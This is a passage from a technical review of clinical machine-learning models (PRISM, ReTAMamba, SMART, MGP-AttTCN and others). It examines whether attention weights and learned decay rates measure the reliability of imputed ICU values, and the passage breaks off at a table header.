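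- $\rho_i$ is the share of the feature's entries in the dataset that hold a real measurement, which is one minus the missing rate. A feature with two readings in 100 slots has a $\rho$ of 0.02.
- $\alpha_{i,t}$ is an attention weight. The network compares a query from the feature's internal vector at the last time step with keys from time $t$, applies a softmax and averages the result.
- $\gamma_i$ is a learned number for each feature, which Zhu and colleagues call the time-decay ratio, and $\beta$ is a learned number that all features share.

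The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones below one. (The paper does not specify which axis the softmax runs along. It cannot be the axis of the averaging, because weights that add up to one always have the same average.)

PRISM then blends the confidence back into the attention weight:

$$\alpha^* = \epsilon\,\alpha + (1-\epsilon)\,C$$

The network also learns the share $\epsilon$. It multiplies its value vectors by the blended weight $\alpha^*$, so this weight determines how much of each feature enters the next step.

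Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau$ is in hours. The table gives the confidence of four entries.

| Last measured | Attention weight $\alpha$ | $\omega$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 48 hours ago | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.005 |
| Now | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 48 hours ago | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.15 |

For a fixed attention weight, confidence falls as a measurement ages, as it should. But a two-day-old measurement with an attention weight of 0.50 has over seven times the confidence of a fresh one with a weight of 0.02. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the blended weight is 0.33 for the old measurement and 0.02 for the fresh one.

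The stale value scores higher because the formula contains the attention weight. Training sets that weight to help predict death, so it can reflect how relevant a feature is, and a score computed from it mixes relevance with reliability. The weight appears twice in the formula, so a larger $\alpha$ raises the numerator and also shrinks the factor $(1-\alpha)$, which slows the decay. At $\alpha = 1$, elapsed time no longer affects the score.

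Attention can easily outweigh time. Over a 48-hour record, the logarithm rises from 1 to at most 3.9, so the age of a measurement can reduce confidence by a factor of at most about four. If two features have the same $\gamma$ and one has more than four times the other's attention weight, that feature will have the higher confidence however old its last measurement is.

The learned $\gamma$ does not separate the two properties either. Zhu and colleagues describe a high $\gamma$ as making confidence decay faster, but $\gamma$ multiplies the whole logarithm, including its value at $\tau = 0$. With an attention weight of 0.1, confidence falls over 48 hours from 0.100 to 0.026 when $\gamma = 1$ and from 0.050 to 0.013 when $\gamma = 2$, a loss of about 74% in both cases. Unless $\alpha/\gamma$ is large enough for the tanh to flatten, $\gamma$ mostly scales a feature's confidence up or down at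 every age.

For features that staff have never measured in a patient, the formula uses the other branch, $\beta\rho$, which contains no attention weight. In the MIMIC-III counts by Liu and colleagues, about 73% of heart rate entries have a real reading. With $\beta = 1$, if a patient had no heart rate reading yet, a value taken from other patients would have a confidence of 0.73. If the attention weight were 0.06 when the first real reading arrived, the confidence would drop to 0.06. A small enough $\beta$ would prevent this, but the formula does not require one, and the paper does not report the learned value.

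An earlier model used nearly the same formula under a different name. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ConCare*, scored each past entry in a feature's history as

$$\zeta = \tanh\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\beta\,\log\big(e+(1-\sigma(q\cdot k))\,\Delta t\big)}\right)$$

where $q \cdot k$ is the match between query and key, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\Delta t$ is the age of the entry and $\beta$ belongs to the feature. They passed the scores through a softmax and called the result time-aware attention. In their account, a low score means that an old record has little bearing on the patient's present condition, which is a statement about relevance. Liantao Ma, the first author of *ConCare*, is also an author of *PRISM*, where a very similar expression becomes a measure of reliability.

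### Does feature confidence improve PRISM's predictions?

Zhu and colleagues tested the components of the confidence score by predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV. The figures are AUPRCs multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Signals in the confidence score | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.42 ± 0.43 |
| Missing rate | 55.11 ± 0.53 |
| Elapsed time | 52.67 ± 2.52 |
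| Both | 55.76 ± 0.90 |

Using both signals gained 1.34 points, about three times the standard error, so the gain is probably real. Elapsed time alone gave the worst average, but its runs varied so much that the drop of 1.75 points could be chance. Adding elapsed time to the missing rate gained 0.65 points, which could also be chance with five runs each. The evidence is therefore clearest for the missing rate, even though it is the less informative signal about an individual value, since a feature's missing rate is the same for every patient.

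PRISM also uses confidence to find similar patients. The distance between two patients grows when confidence in a feature is low for either one, so they do not count as similar merely because software filled in the same number for both. Adding confidence to the distance measure raised the AUPRC from 55.18 to 55.25, far less than the standard deviations of about 0.75. Because confidence depends on attention, two patients with complete records can still appear distant if the network gives their features little weight.

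Zhu and colleagues present a map of attention weights for one MIMIC-IV patient record as evidence that PRISM identifies unreliable features. Switching on the confidence step lowers the weights for capillary refill rate, fraction of inspired oxygen and height, whose missing rates are 99.64%, 93.62% and 99.61%. One record cannot show how often this happens. The formula also partly produces this pattern, because it gives a feature that staff have never measured a confidence proportional to its presence rate, and these three have presence rates close to zero. The map does not compare the weights with the errors in imputed values. If a nurse had measured the patient's height on admission, a low attention weight would wrongly mark that value as unreliable.

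### ReTAMamba: a gate without attention

Kim and Park turn every combination of time and variable into a vector and give it a reliability weight:

$$r = m + (1-m)\,\exp(-\lambda\,\Delta)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for an observed entry and 0 for a missing one, $\Delta$ is the time since the variable's last measurement, and $\lambda$ is the variable's learned decay rate. As a gap lengthens, the weight can only fall, because

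$$\lambda = \mathrm{softplus}(w)+\lambda_{\min}$$

is positive for every possible $w$. (The softplus function, $\log(1+e^w)$, turns any number into a positive one.) The weight contains no attention score, so a feature's importance for predicting death cannot enter it directly.

On eICU, the average learned rate $\lambda$ was 0.1644 for laboratory variables, and their average gap since the last measurement was 6.25 hours. If $\lambda$ is per hour, a missing laboratory entry with that gap has a weight of $\exp(-0.1644 \times 6.25) = 0.36$. Vital signs had an average rate of 0.2044 and an average gap of 1.21 hours, which gives a weight of 0.78. But the paper does not state the unit of $\lambda$, and another of its formulas implies that elapsed time is in minutes. If $\lambda$ is per minute, the weights are practically zero within an hour, and the gate does little more than separate measured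 entries from missing ones.

The model uses these weights to average the vectors within intervals of one, two and four hours:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i r_i z_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

In an interval with one observed entry and two missing entries of weight 0.36 each, the shares would be 58%, 21% and 21%. Because the weights are divided by their sum, only their relative sizes within an interval affect the average. If every entry had a weight of 0.1, the average would be the same as if all of them were fresh. The model therefore also receives the sum of the weights, the share of entries that staff measured, and the average staleness.

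A separate component, the router, then scores the interval summaries and passes the 32 most useful for the prediction to Mamba, a sequence network without attention layers. Because ReTAMamba scores usefulness separately from applying the reliability weight, its gate is easier to interpret than PRISM's confidence.

Kim and Park report that ReTAMamba's AUPRC was 7.51% higher than the average of ten other models on MIMIC-IV, 7.80% higher on eICU and 10.15% higher on PhysioNet 2012. These gains are relative, and the average includes weak competitors. The table compares ReTAMamba with the best competitor on each dataset and with a version of ReTAMamba without the gate.

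| Dataset | ReTAMamba | Without the gate | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.548 | 0.516 | 0.529 |
| eICU | 0.384 | 0.367 | 0.372 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.501 |

Without the gate, ReTAMamba does worse than the best competitor on all three datasets, so the gate clearly helps, though the reason is less certain. The vector for each entry encodes its value, variable, time and elapsed time, but not the mask, so removing the gate also removes the most direct sign of which entries were measured. As with DATA-GRU, the ablation doesn't include a version with a plain yes-or-no flag for whether each entry was measured.

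### What the learned decay rates measure

The average rates for vital signs and laboratory variables differ by 24.3%, which Kim and Park interpret as a sign that the gate has learned how quickly values go out of date. Heart rate does change faster than most blood results, but the difference between the rates is small. They imply that a vital sign loses half its weight in 3.4 hours and a laboratory value in 4.2.

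Researchers who set such limits by hand have varied them much more between variables. For the eICU data, *Improving Clinical Predictions through Unsupervised Time Series Representation Learning* (2018) carried a regularly monitored vital sign forward for at most one hour, an irregularly recorded one for five hours and a laboratory test for a day. After that, it used the patient's own average. ReTAMamba would give a laboratory result close to the one-day limit a weight of only 0.02. Hand-set limits can also be wrong, but they are at least judgements about how long a value stays usable as an estimate.

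Training adjusts the decay rate $\lambda$ to improve the prediction of death, and no term in the objective compares a carried-forward value with the true one. If a patient's lactate was dangerously high at hour 2 but has returned to normal by hour 20, the old reading is a poor estimate of the current level. It may still be a strong predictor of death, because it reflects a period of severe oxygen shortage, so training could produce a low decay rate. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about diagnoses, noting that cerebrovascular disease years ago is still a risk today, whereas an old respiratory infection hardly matters. If a variable has little bearing on death, its decay rate barely affects the loss, so training tends to leave it near its starting value.

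GRU-D, the older network that did better than DATA-GRU on the Hong Kong ulcer records, already combined these two ideas. It moves a missing value from the last observation towards the variable's average, at a learned rate that depends on elapsed time. Che and colleagues introduced GRU-D in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016), and report that the learned decay was almost constant for most variables but large for a few, including body weight. They argue that the body tends to return to a normal state, so an unmeasured value drifts towards a default and the last observation becomes a less accurate estimate of it. They also argue that an old input's influence on the outcome fades, which makes it less useful for prediction.

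If learned rates measured how quickly a patient's values change, different models should roughly agree about the same variable. They often do not.

| Model | Fast learned decay | Slow learned decay |
|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | Weight, arterial pH, temperature, respiratory rate | Most other variables |
| ConCare | Creatinine, potassium, white blood cell count | Weight, albumin, sodium, blood pressure |
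| PRISM | Heart rate, pH, height | Sex, systolic blood pressure |
| ReTAMamba (group averages) | Vital signs, including blood pressure | Laboratory variables, including pH |

Body weight decays quickly in GRU-D and slowly in ConCare. Blood pressure has a low decay rate in PRISM but belongs to the faster group in ReTAMamba, while pH has a high rate in PRISM and belongs to the slower group in ReTAMamba. Differences between patient groups and formulas could explain some of these disagreements, and ReTAMamba's group averages could hide exceptions. Height's high decay rate in PRISM is harder to explain as a change in the patient. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to height being missing from over 99% of the data, so the rate reflects how rarely staff record height.

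The habits of hospital staff can also affect the missing rates. In the eICU data, Kim and Park found that staff had generally taken measurements more often and more recently from patients who later died than from survivors, particularly for inspired oxygen, pH, temperature and blood pressure. High reliability weights are therefore partly a sign of severe illness. Training could adjust $\lambda$ to increase the difference in weights between the sickest patients and the others, which would improve the predictions whether or not the weights tracked the error of the imputed values.

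### What the two signals reveal about one value

A missing rate describes a feature across a whole dataset, so it is the same for a patient who had a lactate test ten minutes ago and one who has never had one. It also often fails to distinguish features from one another. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) counted entries for 40,336 patients at two US hospital systems. Of 26 laboratory variables, 25 had no reading in more than 90% of patient-hours. The exception, glucose, had none in 83%. On PRISM's scale, the other 25 would all have a $\rho$ below 0.10, although some change within hours and others over weeks.

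Elapsed time is specific to the individual patient, and it is related to error. In *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring*, van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues (2023) deleted stretches of 5 to 60 minutes from minute-by-minute recordings of 52 surgical patients, creating 313,740 gaps with known true values, and filled them in by five methods. Errors grew with the length of the gap for every vital sign. Even for the most accurate method, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side, the median error for heart rate rose from 0.9 to 2.6 beats per minute.

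Elapsed time also doesn't capture how much a signal varies. In the same test, van Rossum and colleagues found larger errors in the most variable tenth of their recordings than in the steadiest tenth, and carrying the last value forward was among the methods most sensitive to this difference. Two heart rates that are both 30 minutes old can therefore differ in reliability, yet ReTAMamba's gate would give them the same weight.

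A computer placed the gaps in that experiment at random, but in hospital records clinicians largely decide how long the gaps are, and they tend to leave longer ones when they expect little change. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) justifies carrying values forward by arguing that staff check heart rate far more often than blood pH because heart rate can change faster, so a value has probably changed little since it was last measured. *Predicting High-Flow Nasal Cannula Failure in an ICU* (2021) notes that staff also take measurements more often when a patient is unstable.

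Inferring reliability from missing rates and elapsed time can reverse the ranking that elapsed time alone suggests. In a hypothetical example, two patients are missing glucose from the current slot, and the rate used is the laboratory average of 0.1644 per hour.

| Patient | Last glucose (mg/dL) | Hours since test | Gate weight | True glucose now (mg/dL) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, eating normally | 110 | 12 | 0.14 | 114 | 4 |
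| Unstable, on insulin | 240 | 2 | 0.72 | 150 | 90 |

The gate gives five times as much weight to the estimate with the much larger error. Within one patient, an older value is usually less reliable than a newer one, but a comparison between patients also depends on why staff waited to measure again.

The timing of blood tests depends on hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. Hospitals collect many samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a test at an unusual hour often means that someone is worried about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a clinician orders a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does. A gap between tests that spans the afternoon may therefore be routine, while one of the same length overnight may have ended early because the patient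 got worse.

Staff also test some groups of patients more often than others. *Moving beyond the empty cell* describes an analysis of almost 25,000 MIMIC-IV patients in which clinicians measured glucose 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients, after adjusting for severity and other illnesses. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, treat measurement frequency and missing rates as possible signs of implicit bias. More frequent tests make carried-forward values more recent, so a fixed decay rate gives them higher weights on average. If clinicians test one group more often because they perceive a higher risk, that group's estimates will get higher weights even where its patients' glucose is no steadier and the estimates are no more accurate for the same time since measurement.

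## Where does attention go when a model has no reliability score?

PRISM and ReTAMamba both calculate a score meant to measure how reliable a value is. Other attention models have no such score. Their designers handle a missing value by hiding it from the attention layer, adding a flag that marks it as missing, or filling in an estimate and treating it like a measurement. The meaning of an attention weight on a missing feature depends on which method they use.

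### What a weight on a missing feature can mean

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks based on attention architecture are robust to data missingness*, built all three versions of one network for predicting death in hospital. The network turns each variable $i$ into a short vector $x_i$, with two learned numbers for the variable's name and one number for its standardised value. It then computes a score

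$$s_i = \frac{q\cdot (x_i W^K)}{\sqrt{3}}$$

and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. Unlike in an ordinary Transformer, the query $q$ is the same for all variables and all patients. A variable's score therefore depends only on its own name and value. (This assumes that the network's normalisation step treats each variable separately, as such steps usually do.)

Masking gives a missing variable a weight of practically zero, which shows only that the value is missing. Its absence can still affect the prediction, because the weight it would have received goes to the other variables.

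With a missingness indicator, the network receives a value of zero and a flag of 1 for a missing variable. All patients without a lactate test therefore have the same lactate entry and the same attention score for lactate, and the lactate weight differs between them only because their other scores differ. The weight can reflect how useful the absence of a test is for the prediction, but not how accurately anyone could estimate a particular patient's lactate. Some models replace the flag with a learned vector, or token, for "not measured", which has much the same effect.

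When a missing value is imputed, the network receives an estimate that isn't marked as one. A measured glucose of 180 mg/dL and an imputed one therefore get the same attention weight if the two patients' records are otherwise identical.

### The three versions on the same patients

Zeng and colleagues trained the networks on 65,623 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and tested them on 150,753 stays from eICU, using data from the first 24 hours. About 10% of the training entries and 20% of the test entries were missing. The rates are low because each variable summarises a whole day, such as by its highest or average value. They also deleted 20% to 80% of the recorded values at random, first from the test data and then from the training data.

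| Test | Masking | Indicator | Imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of eICU patients | Below the two best figures | Highest AUROC, 0.869 | Highest AUPRC, 0.497 |
| Calibration | Good | Overestimates risks between 0.3 and 0.7 | Good |
| Values deleted from the test data | Larger loss | Larger loss | Smaller loss |
| Values deleted from the training data | Stable | Stable until 80% are gone | Steady decline |

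No version was best in every respect. The 95% confidence interval for the highest AUPRC runs from 0.480 to 0.513. The team judged calibration by looking at curves, without calculating a metric. Logistic regression with indicators did much worse than any of the three, with an AUROC of 0.781 and an AUPRC of 0.364.

Imputation works better when the gaps are in the test data than when they are in the training data. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because an imputation model trained on nearly complete records can learn how the variables relate to one another and use this to fill sparse records later, while one trained on sparse records may learn misleading patterns.

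Random deletion also changes what a gap means. Among test patients missing less than 10% of their values, 18.8% died, compared with 5.6% of those missing 10% to 20%. A nearly complete record is therefore a sign of severe illness, and deleting values at random makes a very sick patient's record look more like a healthier patient's. This probably misleads a network that has learned to use gaps as evidence, whereas imputation largely hides the gaps.

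The three versions also distributed their attention differently. The masked network gave high average weights to cerebrovascular disease and the white blood cell count, which received little weight in the other two. The indicator network concentrated on a few variables, such as age, type of admission, level of consciousness, urine output and mechanical ventilation. The imputation network spread its attention more evenly. Five networks of the same type, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data, differed less from one another than the three types did.

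Part of the difference comes from how Zeng and colleagues calculated the averages. For the masked network, they averaged each variable's weight only over patients who had a value for that variable. For the other two networks, they averaged over all patients. Liver enzymes had high weights in most of the masked networks, but those averages cover only patients whose doctors had a reason to test the liver.

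Zeng and colleagues explain the even spread in the imputation network by noting that an imputation model estimates a missing variable from the others. An imputed value of an unimportant variable can then receive attention because it contains information about important ones. For example, if the software estimates a missing chloride value partly from kidney function, a high weight on chloride may reflect kidney function. The weight does not show that the chloride estimate is accurate, or even that chloride matters.

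### A high weight on a test nobody ordered

Informative missingness can lead a model to put a high weight on a plainly wrong value. A clinician told Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), as they prepared the sepsis data for *MGP-AttTCN*, that doctors normally assume an unmeasured variable has a healthy value.

Consider a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 intensive-care patients:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
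|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate tested | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Lactate not tested | 700 | 21 | 3.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |

The software fills every gap with 2.8 mmol/L, the average of the tested patients, although most untested patients have a lactate of about 1.2. All 700 untested patients get the same number, so it can't help tell them apart. But knowing that a patient wasn't tested is useful, because it lowers the expected death rate from 8.1% to 3.0%.

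Suppose a network with missingness indicators has three inputs. It adds their weighted signals to a constant of −2 to get the log-odds, then converts the log-odds into a risk.

| Input | Score | Weight | Signal | Weight × signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, not ordered, filled with 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.63 | −2.0 | −1.26 |
| Heart rate, measured | 0.5 | 0.23 | +0.5 | +0.12 |
| Glucose, measured | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

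The total is −3.14, which corresponds to a risk of 4.1%. If the network masked lactate instead, the weight on heart rate would rise to 0.62 and the predicted risk to 15.6%. The lactate entry therefore has a large influence on the prediction, which is justified because the missing test is a good sign. A doctor who took the weight as a sign that the value is reliable would believe the patient's lactate is 2.8, above the usual upper limit of about 2, when it is normal.

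This does not depend on the number 2.8. If the designers had filled the gaps with 0 or 500 and retrained the network, it could have learned the same weights and predictions from the flag. Even without a flag, a network may detect a constant that appears in every gap, as Digitale and colleagues suggested.

*Bi-Axial Transformers* (DeVries, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) may contain a real example. The network creates a vector for every combination of time and measurement, even when the value is missing, and each vector includes a flag for whether staff took the measurement. One attention step relates different measurements taken at the same time, and another relates different times for the same measurement. DeVries and colleagues show the 20 highest weights for one randomly chosen PhysioNet 2012 patient, whose death the network had predicted correctly. Across time, observed entries attended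 strongly to missing ones, which they interpret as a sign that a missing measurement can itself be informative.

The display has two other possible explanations. About 84% of the entries in this dataset are missing, so random attention would also land mostly on missing entries. The displayed part of the network also related different measurements to one another before it compared times. By then, the vector for a missing lactate at hour 6 could already have contained information about the heart rate at hour 6, and the heart rate may have caused the high weight. DeVries and colleagues did see entries that received strong attention across time after information from other measurements had been added to them.

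An ablation in the same paper gives better evidence. When the team trained the network on the flags alone, without any readings or patient details, it still predicted death better than chance. This network's attention weights cannot reflect the reliability of the values, because it receives none. The flags are less informative than the readings, though, since removing the readings from the full data hurt performance most, while versions that kept them came close to the full model.

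Networks that represent missingness explicitly also tend to predict better. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* reports that, on MIMIC-III, two such networks, including GRU-D, consistently outperformed two similar networks that did not represent missingness. Training therefore rewards using gaps as information, and an attention model can do this by giving them weight.

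### Do attention models favour imputed values?

Zhu and colleagues built PRISM's confidence score partly in response to a problem they saw in earlier models. In their introduction, they write that models which reweight features by attention show "an issue of inadvertently prioritizing imputed features". They refer to AdaCare and AICare, two models for health records. They don't include ConCare in this criticism, though they later describe ConCare and AICare as applying attention to data that already contain imputed values.

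The only work Zhu and colleagues cite for the resulting inaccuracies is a 2023 systematic review of deep-learning methods for imputation. The review covers how to fill gaps and does not examine how these models distribute attention. Zhu and colleagues do not measure the models' attention weights on imputed entries, and their attention map of a single patient covers only PRISM.

The models' predictions do not settle the question either. These are the AUPRCs, multiplied by 100, for death in hospital on MIMIC-IV:

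| Model | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| PRISM | 55.92 |
| RETAIN | 54.06 |
| AdaCare | 50.45 |
| ConCare | 49.97 |
| AICare | 49.76 |
| GRU-D | 48.79 |

PRISM does better than the models its paper criticises. But RETAIN, which also uses attention and has no information about missingness, comes close to PRISM. GRU-D, which does use that information, does worst. If attention to imputed values were the main problem, we would expect GRU-D to do better than RETAIN.

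The claim could still be true, since a network that can't distinguish imputed values from measured ones has no direct way to give them less attention. Testing it would require a baseline, because about 75% of the MIMIC-IV entries in this study are missing, and a model that spread its attention evenly would place three quarters of it on imputed values without favouring them. A fair test would compare the average attention weight per entry for measured and imputed values of a single feature, such as glucose. The group was well placed to run this test, because Liantao Ma, who worked on both ConCare and PRISM, is also the first author of the papers on AdaCare and AICare.

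### Reducing the weight of gaps without hiding them

Some designs discourage attention to missing entries but still allow it. *SMART* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus $B_{ij}$ to the score when the entry for hour $i$ attends to the entry for hour $j$ of the same variable. The bonus is 2 if staff measured the variable at both hours, 1 if they measured it at only one and 0 if they measured it at neither. Yu and colleagues did not block missing entries completely because they wanted the network to estimate them internally and use the estimates.

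The bonus is simpler than it looks. If $m$ is 1 for an observed entry and 0 for a missing one, then $B_{ij} = m_i + m_j$. The softmax compares all hours $j$ for a fixed hour $i$, so $m_i$ adds the same amount to every score and cancels out:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}+m_i+m_j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}+m_j)$$

An observed hour therefore always gets $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of a missing hour with the same score, whether or not staff measured the variable at hour $i$. A missing hour can still get more weight than an observed one if its score is high enough. If the missing hour scores 2.0 and the observed hour scores 0.5, the missing hour gets 62% of their combined weight, compared with 82% without the bonus. The bonus also does not distinguish between missing entries, so a one-hour gap after a steady series gets no advantage over a 20-hour gap.

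Removing all information about missingness from SMART lowered its AUPRC from 53.8 to 49.0 on PhysioNet 2012, from 81.7 to 76.4 on a sepsis dataset and from 53.3 to 50.4 for death on MIMIC-III. These are averages over three runs with different data splits. This removed both the input flag and the bonus, so the drop does not show how much the bonus contributes.

### Attention beside uncertainty

Rosnati and Fortuin leave the attention layer without a reliability score but display the uncertainty of each imputed value next to its weight. Their model, MGP-AttTCN, predicts sepsis from 24 vital signs and laboratory values, plus age, gender and first unit of admission. It works in four steps:

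1. A Gaussian process fits all the vital signs and laboratory values together, so a heart rate can help to estimate a missing blood test. (In DATA-GRU, each variable had its own process.)
2. The process produces a joint distribution for the values at each hour, and the software draws several complete records from it.
3. For each drawn record, one network computes a weight $\alpha$ for each hour and another computes a weight $\beta$ for each feature at that hour.
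4. The contribution of a value $y$ to the prediction is $\alpha \times \beta \times y$. To display the weights, Rosnati and Fortuin average them over the draws.

The attention networks never receive the variance. In any one draw, a measured value and a guess are both numbers, and the uncertainty appears only as variation between draws. Suppose a poorly known value comes out as 1.2, −0.9, 0.1 and −0.4 standard deviations from the average in four draws, with $\alpha \times \beta = 0.3$ each time. Its contributions are 0.36, −0.27, 0.03 and −0.12, which add up to zero. A chart of the weights would show 0.3 in every draw, even though the value has no effect on average.

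In Rosnati and Fortuin's example patient, a raised heart rate increased the predicted risk of sepsis and a low prothrombin time (a measure of how quickly blood clots) reduced it. A clinician found these weights plausible, since sepsis tends to raise both. But the low prothrombin times were unmeasured values that the Gaussian process had estimated from the patient's other measurements, with fairly low uncertainty.

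The uncertainty display helps here because it shows a doctor both that the model relies on an estimate and how precise that estimate is under the Gaussian process. The evidence against sepsis came from other measurements, as in Zeng and colleagues' explanation of why imputed values attract attention, but the weight alone would suggest that it came from a clotting test. The Gaussian process also estimates a missing test result from the recorded numbers without accounting for what the clinician told Rosnati and Fortuin, that doctors tend to skip tests they expect to be normal.

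Attention also contributed unevenly to performance. Five hours before the onset of sepsis, MGP-AttTCN had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.635 for an earlier model that also combined a Gaussian process with a convolutional network. On the same labels, removing the hour weights $\alpha$ made no clear difference to the predictions, and Rosnati and Fortuin keep them mainly for interpretation.

### When a hospital changes its testing habits

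A weight that a network learns from doctors' decisions depends on those decisions staying the same. Suppose the hypothetical hospital, to save money, stops giving the lactate test to half of the 300 patients who would have had it, regardless of how ill they are.

| | Not tested | Deaths among them | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 700 | 21 | 3.0% |
| New rule | 850 | 51 | 6.0% |

The patients and the network are the same, so a patient without a lactate test still gets a lactate weight of 0.63 and the same reassuring signal. But untested patients are now twice as likely to die as untested patients in the training data. The average weight on lactate across all patients also changes immediately, because more of them have no lactate test. If the hospital retrains the network, the weight may change again, since a missing test is now less informative. These changes are unrelated to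 how accurately the software can estimate lactate.

A new testing rule could even reverse what a missing result means. If the hospital tested everyone on arrival, the few patients without a result might mostly be those who died before anyone could take blood. A network trained under the old rule would treat their missing lactate as a sign of low risk.

None of the studies above compared attention weights before and after such a change. The random deletions by Zeng and colleagues are a rough substitute, because they remove values regardless of the patient's condition. As deletions in the test data increased, the masked and indicator networks lost more accuracy than the imputation network. In the flags-only result from DeVries and colleagues, testing patterns alone predicted death better than chance, so these patterns contain predictive information that a model could lose.

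Masking removes the arbitrary filled-in number, but a masked network can still learn from which values are present. In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) trained a masked network called NITROGEN on brain scans, genetic data, spinal-fluid tests and patient details. Each feature in NITROGEN supplies its own query, so the network needs two masks. The first stops other features from attending to a missing feature, and the second stops the missing feature from attending to them.

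NITROGEN does not use attention weights to measure importance or reliability. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues find out which features matter by shuffling a feature's values between patients and measuring how much performance drops. They increase a prediction's uncertainty when an important group of tests is missing, and withhold the prediction if the adjusted uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On 882 validation samples, the ordinary uncertainty measure kept 774 predictions with an accuracy of 0.893, and the adjusted one kept 756 with an accuracy of 0.900, so the adjustment withheld 18 more predictions, about 7 of which were wrong. The gain is small, but the comparison directly tests whether the uncertainty identifies errors.

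The team also applied NITROGEN and six other models to two new groups of patients without retraining. The models were trained on ADNI, a North American study in which about 30% of the samples include spinal-fluid tests. The data from the two new groups included no spinal-fluid tests.

| Study | AUROC for Alzheimer's disease against normal cognition, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| ADNI, held-out patients | 0.913–0.935 |
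| AIBL (Australia) | 0.901–0.918 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.689–0.719 |

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on OASIS-3 to its different mix of patients, with more healthy people and fewer with Alzheimer's disease. The AIBL result supports this explanation, because the models did well there even though the spinal-fluid tests were also missing. But it is weak evidence about the effect of changing a hospital's ordering rules. The tests are missing for everyone in AIBL, so their absence does not reflect a doctor's judgement about a particular patient, whereas an unordered lactate test in intensive care often does.

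## Does the spread of an attention weight say more than its size?

In most of the models described so far, a given set of inputs always produces the same attention weights, so a weight of 0.3 comes without a margin of error. Heo and colleagues' network instead computes a distribution for each weight from the patient's data, draws from it many times and averages the resulting predictions. They intend the variance to indicate how confident the model is about a feature's contribution, with a smaller variance meaning more confidence. A doctor might go further and take a large variance as a warning that the value itself is unreliable, perhaps because software imputed it.

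### How a weight gets a spread

Stochastic attention draws its weights at random. An earlier version, developed for describing images, set each weight to either 0 or 1. If a weight is 1 with probability $\mu$, its average is $\mu$ and its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 when $\mu$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $\mu$ is 0.9. Because the average fixes the variance, a network cannot give a feature a medium weight with confidence. Heo and colleagues wanted a weight's uncertainty to vary separately from its strength. They also wanted the uncertainty to differ between patients, because the same feature can be clear in one patient and ambiguous in another.

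Their network therefore computes both a mean and a standard deviation for each attention score $z$, draws the score from a normal distribution, and squashes it into a weight $a$:

$$z \sim N\big(\mu(x,\omega),\, \sigma^2(x,\omega)\big), \qquad a = \pi(z)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's data, $\omega$ is the set of network parameters, and $\pi$ is a squashing function such as the sigmoid. Each draw also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout is meant to capture uncertainty from having too few training patients, while $\sigma$ is meant to capture uncertainty in an individual patient's data.

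Suppose a score has a mean of 1 and the squashing function is the sigmoid.

| Standard deviation of the score | Average weight | Weight one standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.95 |

The noise also lowers the average weight, which Heo and colleagues want for uncertain features. But with a sigmoid, this happens only when the mean score is above zero. If the mean score is −1, the same noise pulls the average weight towards 0.5, raising it from 0.27 to 0.35.

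Their experiments build on RETAIN, by Choi and colleagues, which uses tanh to keep the weights on the embedding's coordinates between −1 and 1. Noise in the score pulls the average of these weights towards zero. If a score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the average weight is 0.35, compared with 0.76 without noise. When the score is one standard deviation below its mean, the weight is −0.76. A wide spread can thus mean uncertainty about whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

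Strength and uncertainty are fully separate only before the sigmoid is applied. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, scores within one standard deviation of 0 give weights between 0.38 and 0.62, but scores within one standard deviation of 4 give weights between 0.97 and 0.99. Weights close to 0 or 1 therefore tend to look certain whatever $\sigma$ is.

### Predictions, calibration and "I don't know"

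Heo and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. Four use 4,000 PhysioNet 2012 records to predict death, a stay of under three days, a cardiac condition, and recovery from surgery. The fifth predicts pancreatic cancer from up to 11 years of South Korean health check-ups for 3,699 people, 1,233 of whom developed the disease. The sixth predicts sepsis in 22,395 MIMIC-III records.

The calibration measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about a group of patients and right about 82% of them, the gap for that group is 8 percentage points. The table includes a version whose noise is the same for every patient.

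| Task | AUROC: RETAIN | Same noise for all | Patient-specific noise | Calibration error: RETAIN | Same noise for all | Patient-specific noise |
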